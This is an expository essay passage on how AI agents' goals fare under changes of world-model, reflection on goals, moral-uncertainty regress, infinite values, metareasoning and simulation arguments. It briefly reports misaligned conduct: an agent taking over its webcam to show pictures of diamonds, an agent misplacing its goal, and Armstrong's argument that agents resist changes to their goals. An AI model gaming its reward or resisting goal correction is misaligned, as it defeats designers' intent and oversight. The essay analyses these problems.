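Σ [D(T₁ ‖ ψT₀φ) + D(T₀ ‖ φT₁ψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ),

where the sum runs over all actions and each D adds up the divergences for all states. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra table in each of the last two terms, which makes the multiplication impossible. The version here follows his explanation in words.)

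Once φ is known, the goal is easy to carry across. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states it might correspond to, weighted by their probabilities:

U₁(new state) = Σ φ(old state, new state) × U₀(old state).

### A corridor with one cell too many

De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to move past an end. Its sensor identifies each end but gives the same reading in both middle cells. The agent's goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

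Most people would expect the agent to go to the new right end. De Blanc allows that, less plausibly, it might stop one cell short, at the fourth cell from the left, because that cell used to be the right end. Any other answer seems wrong to him.

His program started from random tables and improved them by small changes, a procedure known as hill climbing. The best φ from ten runs was:

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
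|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ends match the ends, and the new middle cell is divided almost equally between the two old middle cells.

The matching table ψ translates old cell 2 into new cell 2 with a probability of 0.715, and most of the remaining probability goes to new cell 3. For a move to the right from new cell 1, the test starts from the corresponding old cell 1, where the old model predicts a move to old cell 2. Translating that prediction back gives new cell 2, the correct answer, a probability of 0.715, so the mismatch is log₂(1/0.715), or about 0.48 bits. For a move to the right from new cell 2, the same procedure gives the correct cell a probability of only 0.283, a mismatch of 1.8 bits. From new cell 4, the prediction is exact.

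If the goal gives a utility of 1 to one old cell and 0 to the others, its translation is that cell's row in the table. The goal of standing at the right end becomes 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, so the agent walks to the new right end. De Blanc's sensor helps because it identifies the right end in both models.

The sensor doesn't help in this way if the agent's goal is to stand in old cell 2. The same table translates this goal into values of 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0 for the five new cells. New cell 2 is worth as much as old cell 2 was, and the middle cell is worth about half as much. The old goal has no exact counterpart in the new corridor, but the agent can still rank the cells and choose a plan.

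De Blanc's agent can stay in place only at the ends, by walking into the wall. If it adds up its utility over time, it does best by moving back and forth between new cells 2 and 3, which gives an average of about 0.75 per step. Moving between cells 1 and 2 would give only 0.5. The agent is carrying out the best available plan, though an observer might mistake its movement for indecision.

De Blanc notes that a goal or belief translated from one model to the other and back returns almost intact. This is a fair description of the old cells (old cell 2 returns to itself with a probability of 0.851), but it overstates how well the new middle cell is preserved, since that cell returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276.

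### What could go wrong in the translation

A translation would freeze the agent only if it made every reachable state equally good. Suppose φ matched each new cell with all four old cells at 25% each. Every new cell would then be worth 0.25 under the goal of standing at the right end, and the agent would have no reason to move. But these tables would also predict the same sensor readings in every cell, so the method would score them badly. A translation that predicts well has to preserve differences between states, so some states will usually still be better than others.

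The search is also unlikely to run forever. Hill climbing can stop at any time with the best tables found so far, but it may stop at a poor translation. De Blanc's program found several local optima, tables that no small change improves even though better ones exist. If the agent accepted one of these, it could end up with a different goal and pursue it confidently.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and computationally intractable for large models. He leaves open how to handle continuous models, steps of different lengths, and agents whose sensors or motors change. He also questions the distinction the method relies on, between being unsure which model is right and being unsure which state the world is in. A designer could instead give the agent one large model, assign utilities to only some of its states, and have the agent generalise to the rest.

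A forum thread with the same title as the paper, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems*, contains two more criticisms. One commenter thought it highly premature to look for specific algorithms, because changing ontologies raises so many hard philosophical problems. Another asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is not symmetrical, and whether an AI that used it might behave erratically when it changed ontologies. De Blanc adds up the mismatch in both directions, so swapping the old and new models does not change the total. The choice of measure still matters, because another measure might favour a different translation. The method also does not ensure that an agent which changes models twice ends up with the same goal as one that switches directly from the first model to the last, so each change might blur the goal a little more.

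The crisis need not interrupt the agent. De Blanc expects that in practice a designer would give the agent many possible ontologies from the beginning, specify the goal in one of them, and have a program translate it into the others before anyone switches the agent on. The agent would then have a complete utility function whichever ontology turned out to be right, provided the designer had included it.

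### An agent that never gives up its first ontology

De Blanc's agent replaces one ontology with another, but an agent may be unable to do that. If its goal and all its hypotheses use the same ontology, new evidence can change the probability of each hypothesis but cannot introduce one that uses a different ontology. The goal then always has a defined value, so there is no ontological crisis in de Blanc's sense.

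In the corridor, for example, such an agent might only be able to consider worlds with four cells. When reaching the right end takes one more step than expected, it can conclude that moves to the right sometimes fail, and it will still try to reach the right end. If its hypotheses can't explain what it observes even clumsily, its predictions stay bad, but it can keep acting on them.

The article *ontology identification*, on LessWrong, works through a more extreme case. An agent has to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, which its designers define as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. The designers know about atoms but not what atoms are made of, so they build a variant of AIXI that can consider only universes made of indivisible atoms. To avoid other difficulties, the article also assumes that the agent has a fixed rule for working out what its webcam would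 show in each universe.

When this agent sees the results of quantum experiments, it cannot conclude that atoms have parts. Its simplest remaining explanation is that an enormous computer, itself made of indivisible atoms, is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the webcam. The agent then tries to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe outside that computer. The article concludes that it is unclear what the agent would do.

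This agent has in effect concluded that it is looking at a simulation because its designers left it no better explanation, rather than because of any argument about simulations. It does not stall. It has a definite goal and a world-model that fits its observations, but it has no interest in the diamonds its designers wanted.

The same article explains why an agent may also keep acting when its goal has lost its meaning in nearly every world it considers likely. Suppose the agent can consider universes made of quarks but gives all of them the same utility, since none contains indivisible carbon atoms. Its actions in those universes can't change its utility, so it behaves exactly as if it had ruled out quarks. Its choices depend entirely on the universes that do contain such atoms, even if their total probability is one in a billion.

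An agent might not shut down on finding that its goal refers to nothing. If it maximises expected utility and gives any probability to a world where the goal makes sense, it will usually have a reason to prefer some actions to others. But it may then act for the sake of a world that does not exist, and its behaviour in the real one could be hard to predict.

### Finding the diamonds again

People would instead expect a sensible diamond maker to carry on making diamonds after learning that atoms have parts. It would decide that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons. *Ontology identification* calls this utility rebinding and reports that nobody has a formula for it. Ontology identification is the general problem of finding, within a learned world-model, the things a goal is about.

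One approach is to describe the object by its structure. A program could search each new model for things that contain six smaller parts of a certain kind and are bound to four similar things. This requires a language for world-models in which such structures can be identified, and designers who understand the language well enough to guess what carbon would look like in it.

An agent could stall if it can't find what its goal refers to in its world-model. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes goals for which the designer specifies certain objects and the agent matches the specification to structures in the model it has learned. If no structure matches, the agent "fails", or continues to search its environment for one that does. Without a limit on this search, the agent might never start pursuing its goal. A time limit would end the search but leave the agent without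 a goal to act on.

The designer could tell the agent to ask its programmers. This makes sense when several structures match the description and the differences affect what the agent should do. But the agent also has to find the programmers in its new model. If its instructions describe them as beings made of carbon atoms, and it can find only quantum fields, it has the same problem.

Even a successful search may leave the agent with a decision to make. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same chemical bonds. An agent that knew nothing about neutrons could not have had a view on whether carbon-14 diamonds count as diamonds. *Ontology identification* compares this with deciding how much to care about chimpanzees, which have many, but not all, of the mental abilities that people value in one another. Someone who thinks of a person as an indivisible whole has no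 reason to ask which of these abilities matter. Once someone sees that a category has parts, where they draw its boundary depends partly on what they value, and more information about the world may not settle it. An agent can adopt a rule for such cases and continue, though its makers might have preferred a different rule.

New physics is also an unusually dramatic example. A practical agent would design an aeroplane by thinking about wings rather than individual atoms. It would think about atoms when doing chemistry and about nuclei when building a reactor. According to *Ontology identification*, such an agent would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered any new physics, and this change could already stop its goal from referring to the right objects. *Embedded Agency* similarly discusses ontological crises as part of the problem of reasoning with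 models at several levels, which standard probability theory does not explain well.

People have similar difficulties. Someone who learns that everything consists of atoms may wonder what that means for love, free will or other people. According to *ontology identification*, human desires attach to the brain's ordinary representations of people, and thinking about a collection of atoms does not activate them. De Blanc suggests studying how people reinterpret their values in such cases, since an AI meant to serve human values might need to do something similar.

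### Goals about what the agent perceives

A designer can avoid the crisis by stating the goal in terms of the agent's percepts. AIXI, for instance, maximises the numbers that arrive in its reward channel. The format of those numbers stays the same even if AIXI revises its model of what produces them, including atoms and fields.

De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because builders want an agent to change its surroundings, and a reward is only a stand-in for those changes. An agent whose goal is for its webcam to show diamonds can achieve that goal exactly as written by building a machine that takes control of the webcam and displays pictures of diamonds. The designers have avoided a goal that may lose its meaning, but the goal they chose instead is not what they want.

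They cannot easily fix this by making AIXI look past the webcam. Its hypotheses are programs that predict its percepts, and AIXI uses only their output. One program might contain a detailed map of every atom, while another might predict equally well by simulating a civilisation whose scientists work out what the webcam will show next. We can't expect a general rule to find the number of real diamonds in both. *Ontology identification* suggests restricting the agent to hypotheses in a language of objects and causes, in which a program could look for whatever causes the pictures of diamonds.

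Soares's *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (2015) divides the task of an agent inside its world into two problems. The first is induction, in which the agent has to use its sensory data to infer a universe that contains and computes it. The second is interaction, in which the agent has to learn to achieve complex goals in that universe. Goals about percepts protect such an agent from changes in its world-model less than they protect AIXI, because its model also has to locate the reward channel within the universe.

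### Concepts that survive a change of model

Some concepts carry over from one theory to another more reliably than others. Temperature, for example, remained useful after physicists replaced the classical model of atoms with a quantum one. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when an agent can be sure in advance that a concept will have a counterpart in someone else's model.

They study latent variables, which are quantities that a model uses to explain observations without observing them directly. Two agents, Alice and Bob, have learned models of the same environment. They make the same predictions about two observable parts of it, X₁ and X₂, but may use different latent variables to explain them. Wentworth and Lorell use two conditions to describe a latent:

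- **Mediation:** once we know the latent, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. The latent accounts for everything that connects them.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to determine the latent, and so is X₂.

A latent that satisfies both redundancy and mediation is a natural latent. One example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. It satisfies redundancy because measuring either of two well-separated regions is enough to determine the temperature almost exactly. It satisfies mediation because, once the temperature is known, the detailed motion in one region provides almost no information about the motion in the other.

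Bob may use any latent that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is natural. Anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could then work out the value of Alice's.

The exact version has a short proof. If Alice's latent is natural, then by redundancy it equals some function f(X₁) and also some function g(X₂). Once the value of Bob's latent is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent by mediation, so f(X₁) and g(X₂) are independent too. Two independent quantities that are always equal must be constant, so fixing Bob's latent also fixes Alice's.

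For the converse, suppose Bob uses X₁ as his latent. This satisfies mediation, because someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by being told X₁ again. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob could also have used X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₂ as well. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

The theorem also holds approximately, which matters because exact natural latents are rare. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails was more common in each. The two batches nearly always have the same majority unless the coin is close to fair. Given the second batch, the average uncertainty about the first majority is only 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees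 that, given the coin's bias, the average uncertainty about the majority is at most about 0.12 bits.

For the cold store, this suggests stating the goal in terms of temperature, a quantity that separate regions of air share, rather than in terms of atoms. A new physical theory might describe the air in completely different terms. If it makes the same predictions about two of those regions and explains the connection between them, its latent variables must determine the temperature, at least approximately. The agent can then in principle evaluate its old goal in the new model.

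The theorem applies only where the old and new models make the same predictions, but agents often adopt a new model because its predictions differ. In the corridor, the old model predicts three moves from the left end to the right end and the new one predicts four, so the theorem does not cover those observations. It can cover only observations that the old model already predicted correctly. Some pairs of observations also have no exact natural latent. Two single flips of the coin with unknown bias are more likely to match than to differ. The bias explains this, but it can't be determined from one flip, and neither can anything else that would explain it. A designer may want something for which no natural latent exists.

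The theorem also doesn't provide a method for finding the translation. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. An agent that changes its own model faces the same problem, and it could still stall if it doesn't limit its search.

They do give a reason to expect that many concepts survive. A natural latent contains the least information needed to explain the connection between the two observations, so a system with limited capacity that must predict one from the other will tend to represent it. They also cite evidence that people can usually find recognisable concepts inside neural networks, and that modern networks largely converge on similar internal representations. If so, an agent that replaces its world-model may keep most of the concepts its goal depends on. But similar representations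 do not show that the goal stays attached to them. To test that, an experimenter would have to change how a trained agent represents its world and then observe what it pursues.

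## Asking what a goal is for and when to stop thinking

An agent whose goal survives every change of world-model can still ask why it should pursue that goal. If the warehouse agent asks why it should want money, it can name a further goal and ask the same question about that one, return to a goal it has already named and reason in a circle, or stop at a terminal goal.

### No fact proves a goal

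In 1739 the philosopher David Hume observed that writers on morality slide from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be. Facts alone do not entail that anyone ought to do anything. The warehouse agent can establish that ordering forty pallets would earn $900, but it can conclude that it ought to order them only if it adds the premise that it ought to earn money.

The halting agent imagined by Turchin and Denkenberger goes further than Hume did. Its reasoning has three steps:

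1. No observed fact proves that I ought to pursue my goal.
2. I ought not to pursue a goal that I cannot prove.
3. So I ought to stop.

The problem is step 2, which is itself a claim about what the agent ought to do. No fact proves it, so an agent that applied the standard consistently would have to give up step 2 along with its goal. It would then have no reason either to order stock or to stop ordering it.

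A more basic reply is that an agent can act on a goal without proving it. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any terminal goal. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong compares this to Hume's view that reason and morality are independent. Armstrong defends a narrower version that excludes goals too complex to use and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence.

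The simplest case is an agent that maximises expected utility. Its calculation does not use the premise that it ought to want what its utility function rewards. A designer could replace the function without changing the rest of the program. Armstrong quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. It is just as hard to see why getting better at chess would make a computer resign on the grounds that no fact proves checkmate is worth pursuing.

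Such an agent would also use its present goal to judge whether to drop that goal. If the warehouse agent expects to earn $900 a day with its goal and nothing without it, the agent will rank dropping the goal last. Armstrong similarly argues that agents that improve themselves have a reason to keep their goals from changing, because a change would make them less likely to achieve the goals they have now.

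Even if every sufficiently intelligent reasoner lost its goals by reflecting on them, one of Armstrong's arguments suggests a way to build an intelligent agent that keeps its goal. A designer could build a very intelligent system that only answers questions about the consequences of actions, and connect it to a simpler program with a fixed goal. The simpler program would query the system about each action and choose the one that best serves the goal. It would not examine why it has that goal, but the combined system would still act very intelligently.

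These arguments are about which agents could exist. Armstrong does not try to show how goals change as an agent becomes more intelligent, and he points out that neural networks and people have no separate utility function. His case is strong against the idea that intelligence alone forces an agent to abandon an unproved goal. It gives much less reason to expect that a particular trained system will keep its goals through long reflection, since people sometimes lose interest in a career by thinking about it.

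One of the goals that Armstrong excludes would stall an agent, because the agent would need twenty years each time it checked what the goal was. An impossible goal need not have this effect. Armstrong's example is an agent that wants to disprove a basic rule of classical logic. It would soon realise that it has to prove classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally tried to do, and it could start trying. A contradiction in a friendly AI's goals, another item on Turchin and Denkenberger's list, might therefore not stall the AI.

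### Agents that have to find their goals

The worry is more serious for an agent that has not yet settled on a goal. If its designers instruct it to find out which goal is correct and to do nothing until it has a proof, they have written step 2 into its program. If Hume was right, no amount of evidence about the world will complete the search, and a time limit would end the search but leave the agent without a goal.

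Coherent extrapolated volition, which Turchin and Denkenberger consider especially vulnerable, does not have to work like this. What people would want if they were wiser is a very hard question, but it is a factual one, so evidence can help answer it. The agent's most general goal, to serve those wishes, stays the same while its more specific aims change. A more likely problem is that the question has no stable answer. Turchin and Denkenberger also warn that an AI extrapolating human values might never converge, or might arrive at the values of one group. An AI that never converged would be unstable, and one that settled on a single group's values could act wrongly without hesitating.

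An agent can also act while unsure about its goal. If nothing is worth pursuing, every action has a value of zero, so that possibility does not affect how the agent ranks its actions, just as universes without indivisible atoms did not affect the diamond maker's choices. Even if the warehouse agent is 99.9% sure that nothing matters, it still prefers an order that earns $900 to one that earns $700, because their expected values are 0.90 and 0.70.

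This works only if the agent assigns every action a value of zero under the hypothesis that nothing matters. If it treats these values as undefined, the weighted sums are undefined too, and even a 1% probability that nothing matters leaves it unable to rank its actions. The designer has to make the agent disregard hypotheses that give no ranking of actions. The agent also has to accept that it should weigh goals by their probability, and it may be unsure about that as well.

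### Not knowing how to handle uncertainty

Suppose an agent is unsure which of two moral theories is correct and considers them equally likely. A risky plan is worth 1 under one theory and 0 under the other. The agent could use an averaging rule, which values the plan at 0.5, or a cautious rule, which takes the midpoint between the average and the worst case and values it at 0.25. If the agent does not know which rule is correct, it needs a further rule for combining 0.5 and 0.25, and it may be unsure about that one too.

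The regress seems to leave the agent without an answer, but the numbers here converge. Suppose the agent considers the same two rules at every level and always finds them equally likely:

| Level | Averaging rule | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.313 |
| 3 | 0.344 | 0.328 |
| 4 | 0.336 | 0.332 |

The gap between the averaging value and the cautious value shrinks to a quarter of its size at each level. The averaging value plus twice the cautious value is always 1, so both must approach 1/3. The agent can find this fixed point with algebra instead of working through the levels one by one.

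The agent can keep climbing forever even when the fixed point exists. Suppose it compares the risky plan with a safe one and moves up a level whenever the two rules rank the plans differently. If the safe plan is worth 0.30, both rules rank the risky plan higher at level 2, so the agent stops. If the safe plan is worth exactly 1/3, the averaging rule always ranks the risky plan higher and the cautious rule always ranks the safe one higher, so the agent never stops, even though the two plans are equal in value.

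More generally, every plan has a definite value at the end of the regress under the following conditions:

- The agent considers finitely many rules, and they all measure value on the same scale.
- Each rule gives every plan a value, whatever the agent is unsure about.
- A small change in the values that go into a rule makes only a small change in its result.
- The same rule is correct at every level.
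- When the figures for a plan differ, its value lies strictly between the lowest and the highest of them.

The regress can also continue past every finite level, as transfinite sequences do in mathematics. The third and fourth conditions are then unnecessary. But no machine can carry the regress that far, so this version shows only that an answer exists.

The last condition excludes rules that never compromise, such as judging every plan by its worst case. Suppose a plan has a 99% chance of being worth 1 and a 1% chance of being worth 0, and at every level the agent is 99% confident in averaging and 1% confident in the worst-case rule. Averaging gives 0.99 at level 1, 0.99² at level 2 and 0.99ⁿ at level *n*, because the worst-case rule contributes a zero each time. After 917 levels, the plan looks worse than a guaranteed payoff of 0.0001, even though the agent almost entirely rejects the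 rule that caused the decline. If the agent also gives some credence to judging plans by their best case, the values still range from 0 to 1 at every level and never converge.

The answer can also keep changing. The philosopher William MacAskill constructed a case in 2014 with two acts and two possible states of the world:

| | State 1 (probability 18/23) | State 2 (probability 5/23) |
|---|---|---|
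| Act 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Act 2 | 1 | 0 |

The agent has a credence of 18/23 in averaging and 5/23 in a "square root" rule, which averages the square roots of each act's advantage over the worse act. Averaging gives Act 1 a value of 20/23 and Act 2 a value of 18/23. The square root rule gives them 10/23 and 18/23. If only differences between the acts matter, the agent can subtract each rule's lower value from both of its values and multiply everything by 23/2. Averaging then gives 1 and 0, and the square root rule gives 0 and 4. This is the original table with the acts swapped. The next level swaps them again, and so on without end, so averaging ranks a different act first at each level.

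The first condition rules out this case because it does not let the agent choose a new scale at each level. The square root rule is also suspicious on its own, since how its results compare with those of averaging depends on whether value is measured in, say, dollars or cents.

A designer can tell the agent to stop at some level. Robinson (2025), in *The AI-design regress*, shows that people who design AI to make moral decisions face a similar regress. She argues that existing strategies for deciding where to stop are too arbitrary or too hard to implement, and proposes a new one. But an arbitrary stopping point is enough to prevent a stall. An agent that always applies the averaging rule at level 3 will reach a decision, though it may be a bad one.

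### When the total is already infinite

An agent that wants to increase the total value in the world faces a different problem. If the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many happy lives, the total may already be infinite, and adding or removing five happy lives would leave it infinite. Every act then seems to lead to the same total, so the agent has no reason to prefer one over another. Bostrom called this "infinitarian paralysis" in 2011. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022) explain in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* that the problem affects many theories that tell us to care about the far future, including the view that we should maximise expected total value.

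Even if the agent doubts that the universe is infinite and gives an infinite total a probability of only one in a billion, the expected total is still infinite, because any positive fraction of infinity is infinite. The possibility that nothing matters is less troublesome, because it leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. If the universe may also contain infinite suffering, the expected total is undefined, because it is infinity minus infinity.

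Most agents do not have this problem, which arises for agents that care equally about everything everywhere. The warehouse agent counts the money in one account, and happiness in distant galaxies does not change the balance. An agent also gets finite totals if its utility function has an upper limit or if it discounts distant value steeply enough.

The usual repair is to compare the differences between outcomes instead of their totals. For acts A and B, the agent calculates

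Σ [value of place *i* under A − value of place *i* under B],

where the sum runs over all places. Imagine an endless row of towns, each worth 1. Act A raises one town to 3, and act B raises two other towns to 2.5 each. Both totals are infinite, but A adds 2 and B adds 3, so B is better by 1. The towns that neither act affects contribute zero. Tarsney and Wilkinson argue that many ways of extending ordinary theories to infinite worlds have this result. If we can affect only a finite part of the universe, or can predict our effects only there, we can reason as if nothing else existed.

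The comparison gives no clear answer when two acts differ in infinitely many places. Suppose act A is better than act B by 1 in the first town, worse by 1 in the second, better by 1 in the third, and so on. The running total alternates between 1 and 0 forever. If we count two of the better towns for every worse one, we still include every town, but the total grows without limit. The result depends on the order of counting, and places in space have no natural order. We also have to match the places or people in one outcome with those in the other, which is difficult if the two acts lead to different people being born.

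Tarsney and Wilkinson acknowledge that our actions would have infinite predictable effects in some improbable but possible physical scenarios, which they regard as a substantial unresolved problem. If an agent gives such a scenario any probability above zero, that scenario may dominate every comparison the agent makes, or leave some comparisons undefined.

Even a complete tie, which causes paralysis in theory, need not stop a program. In standard computer arithmetic, infinity plus five is infinity, and a common way to find the best action is to keep the first one on the list unless a later one is strictly better. If every action scores infinity, such a program returns the first action, an arbitrary choice that might be to do nothing or to launch the drones.

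A similar error can occur with finite values. Computers usually store decimal numbers to about sixteen significant digits, so adding 5 to 10²⁰ gives 10²⁰ again. An agent that calculates the total value of a very large but finite world could fail to distinguish an act that saves five lives from one that saves none. Comparing differences solves this problem because the program never adds the small number to the large one.

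### Deciding how long to think

Thinking takes time and computation, so an agent has to decide how much of it to do. But that decision also takes thought, and so does deciding how much thought to give it. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) begins with the statistician Leonard Savage's remark that, under the standard theory of rational choice, someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π must calculate that digit, even if the calculation costs more than the prize.

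Lipman considers an agent that can take either $100 or the value of a complicated formula. For instance, the formula might pay nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. The agent can read the formula but does not know the result, so it treats the result as uncertain. Besides taking one of the two payments, it might try to calculate the answer, use an approximation, or buy a book of algorithms to help it choose a method. Each of these options brings new uncertainty, such as how long the calculation will take, and new ways to reduce it.

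Lipman builds a sequence of ever larger sets of options. The first contains only the actions, the next adds procedures for choosing an action, and the one after that adds procedures that can also investigate those procedures. He proves that the sequence reaches a fixed point, a set that already includes every way of resolving the agent's uncertainty about the options in it. He assumes some limit, possibly infinite, on how many aspects of its uncertainty the agent can investigate in one computation.

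The sequence of levels generally has to extend beyond 1, 2, 3, ... because a single procedure might investigate the actions, then the procedures for choosing actions, then the procedures for choosing those, without end. Such a procedure doesn't belong to any numbered level. The numbered levels are enough if each computation has finitely many possible results and uses finitely many levels of uncertainty, and the number of steps is limited. A real computer with a deadline meets these conditions.

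In Lipman's model, the theorist works through this sequence of levels to describe the agent's options, but the agent does not have to. It picks the option that looks best before any calculation, and it can always act without thinking further. Lipman therefore shows that the regress of deliberation does not make choice impossible, but he does not give a method for choosing well. His proof does not construct the fixed point, and the agent's first impressions may be badly wrong. He also notes that no procedure can resolve uncertainty about itself.

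Lipman's model also allows procedures that compute forever. He points out that an agent cannot be expected to recognise them all, since no algorithm can decide which procedures stop. An agent might therefore choose one because it looked promising. He adds that his results still hold if every procedure has a fixed maximum number of steps, so a designer can remove this danger without losing the fixed point.

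A more practical approach comes from the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who treated each computation as an action with a cost and a benefit. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning*, summarises a chapter of their book *Do the Right Thing*. An agent should not compute when the cost in time exceeds the gain, or when the result can make no difference. The net value of a computation is

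expected value of the best action afterwards − value of the best action now − cost of the computation.

Suppose option A is worth 0.60, and option B is equally likely to be worth 0.30 or 0.80. B is worth 0.55 on average, so without further thought the agent takes A and gets 0.60. If it knew B's value, it would take B half the time and A otherwise, for an average of

0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.70.

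Knowing the answer is therefore worth 0.10. If one step of thought reveals it with probability 0.1, the expected gain from that step is 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.01. If the agent loses 0.02 by taking the step, the step's net value is −0.01, and the agent should take A at once. Persisting would not help, because the agent would need ten steps on average, losing 0.20 in total, to gain 0.10.

A question has no value to the agent if the agent cannot answer it or if the answer would not change what it does. If the warehouse agent would order forty pallets no matter why anything exists, it has no use for an answer, so it goes back to work if thinking about the question would take any time or computation. An agent that followed this rule perfectly would skip most of the questions on Turchin's list.

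The difficulty is recognising such a question. Suppose a step now costs only 0.002. An agent that always expects a 10% chance of success will keep thinking, because each step seems to bring a net gain of 0.008. If the question has no answer, the agent never stops. It has to learn from its failures. Say it starts with a 50% belief that the question is answerable, in which case each step succeeds with probability 0.1. After *n* failures, that belief has fallen to

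0.9ⁿ / (0.9ⁿ + 1).

Another step is worth taking only while the belief is above 20%. The belief is still about 20.3% after 13 failures but drops to 18.6% after 14, so the agent gives up then, having used up 0.028.

An agent can also stop thinking too soon. Suppose that two steps of thought would certainly reveal B's value, but the first alone would not affect the choice. Taking both steps would bring a net gain of 0.06, after subtracting 0.02 for each. An agent that looks only one step ahead sees no benefit in the first step and never starts. Looking further ahead avoids this mistake but takes more computation, which must also be worth using.

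Practical systems therefore estimate the value of thinking roughly. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* describes earlier work, including that of Russell and Wefald, as relying on simplifications and approximations. Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, makes the estimate for smaller pieces of work. With earlier methods, a chess program, for example, would decide whether to evaluate all the positions that could follow from a given one. With Russell's method, it can decide after each position whether to evaluate another, so it can stop as soon as it has found a good enough move. None of these methods calculates how much thought to devote to the estimate itself, and then how much to devote to that calculation. The designer chooses a rule that takes little computation, and the program runs it.

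Such a rule can still fail if the agent's utility has no upper limit. Turchin's list includes the possibility that some piece of code could push an AI's utility to infinity. If the agent assigns even a tiny probability to finding such code with another step of thought, that step has infinite expected value. No finite penalty for thinking can outweigh that, so the agent keeps searching. A limit on utility removes the problem. If no outcome can be worth more than 1 and the agent already has an option worth 0.60, thinking can gain it at most 0.40. If each step lowers its utility by 0.02, it should never begin a line of thought that it expects to take more than 20 steps.

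## Arguments about being in a simulation

An agent can skip a question if the answer would not change what it does. Whether it is in a simulation is harder to skip, because whoever runs the simulation could reward the agent, punish it or switch it off, so the answer might affect which action is best. But the agent may have no way to find out, because a good enough simulation provides the same observations as a real world.

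### From counting to belief

The best-known argument comes from Bostrom's *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003). He assumes that a computer can produce conscious minds, and considers advanced civilisations that could simulate their own ancestors in great detail. Let *f* be the fraction of civilisations like ours that eventually run such simulations, and N the average number that each of them runs. If every simulation contains about as many people as the real history it copies, the fraction of people who live in simulations is

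fN / (fN + 1).

If only 1% of civilisations run simulations, but each of them runs 10,000, then there are on average 100 simulations per civilisation, and about 99% of people are simulated. Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true, but does not claim to know which: almost all civilisations die out before they can run such simulations, almost none of the survivors want to, or almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

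Bostrom uses a principle of indifference to get from the fraction of people who are simulated to a belief about oneself. Under this principle, someone who knows that 99% of people with experiences like theirs are simulated, and has no information about which group they belong to, should be 99% confident that they are simulated. In *Are You a Sim?*, the philosopher Brian Weatherson objects to a broad reading of the principle, because particular information should override general proportions. If 99% of the people in a stadium support the home team, a visiting fan who remembers buying an away ticket should ignore that figure. Bostrom's principle allows for this, since it applies only where such information is missing. The disagreement is therefore over what counts as information, such as whether seeing a table is evidence of a real table when a simulated person would have the same experience.

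### Dr Evil and his duplicate

The philosopher Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004) describes a case in which the agent knows that a duplicate of him exists. Dr Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the moon when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never sends false or misleading messages. The Force writes that it has created a duplicate of him in a replica of the base, and that the duplicate is having exactly the same experiences, including reading this message. The Force will treat the duplicate well if he surrenders within ten minutes and torture him if he doesn't.

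Elga argues that Dr Evil should think he is equally likely to be the original or the duplicate, and should surrender to avoid the risk of torture. He can't use his memories of growing up to work out which one he is, because the duplicate has them too.

Elga's argument for the equal split uses a man named Al. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, and they duplicate him whatever the result. Al and the duplicate then wake up in the same state of mind. Elga makes three claims about what Al should believe:

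1. The probability of heads is 10%, since Al has learned nothing about the coin.
2. It would still be 10% if he found out that he is Al.
3. It would also be 10% if he found out that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails.

The second and third claims imply that "Al and tails" must be as probable as "duplicate and tails". Tails has a 90% probability in total, so each gets 45%. "Al and heads" must then have 5%, because heads makes up a tenth of the cases in which he is Al. "Duplicate and heads" gets the remaining 5%, so Al has a 50% chance of being the duplicate.

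The third claim is the controversial one. Elga supports it with a version in which only one of the two wakes up, Al after heads and the duplicate after tails. Someone was going to wake up with these memories either way, so waking up should not change his confidence about how the coin landed. A critic can reply that this assumes what Elga wants to prove. If Al's memories made him 90% sure that he is Al, then waking up would raise his probability of heads to 50%. Elga thinks whoever wakes up should not be so confident of heads when tails is nine times as likely. His intuition is strong, but someone who trusts their memories more than he does can consistently reject it.

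In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson objects that principles like Elga's usually confuse uncertainty with risk. A fair coin toss involves risk because its odds are known. Someone who has no idea of the odds faces uncertainty, which does not justify assigning a probability of exactly 50%.

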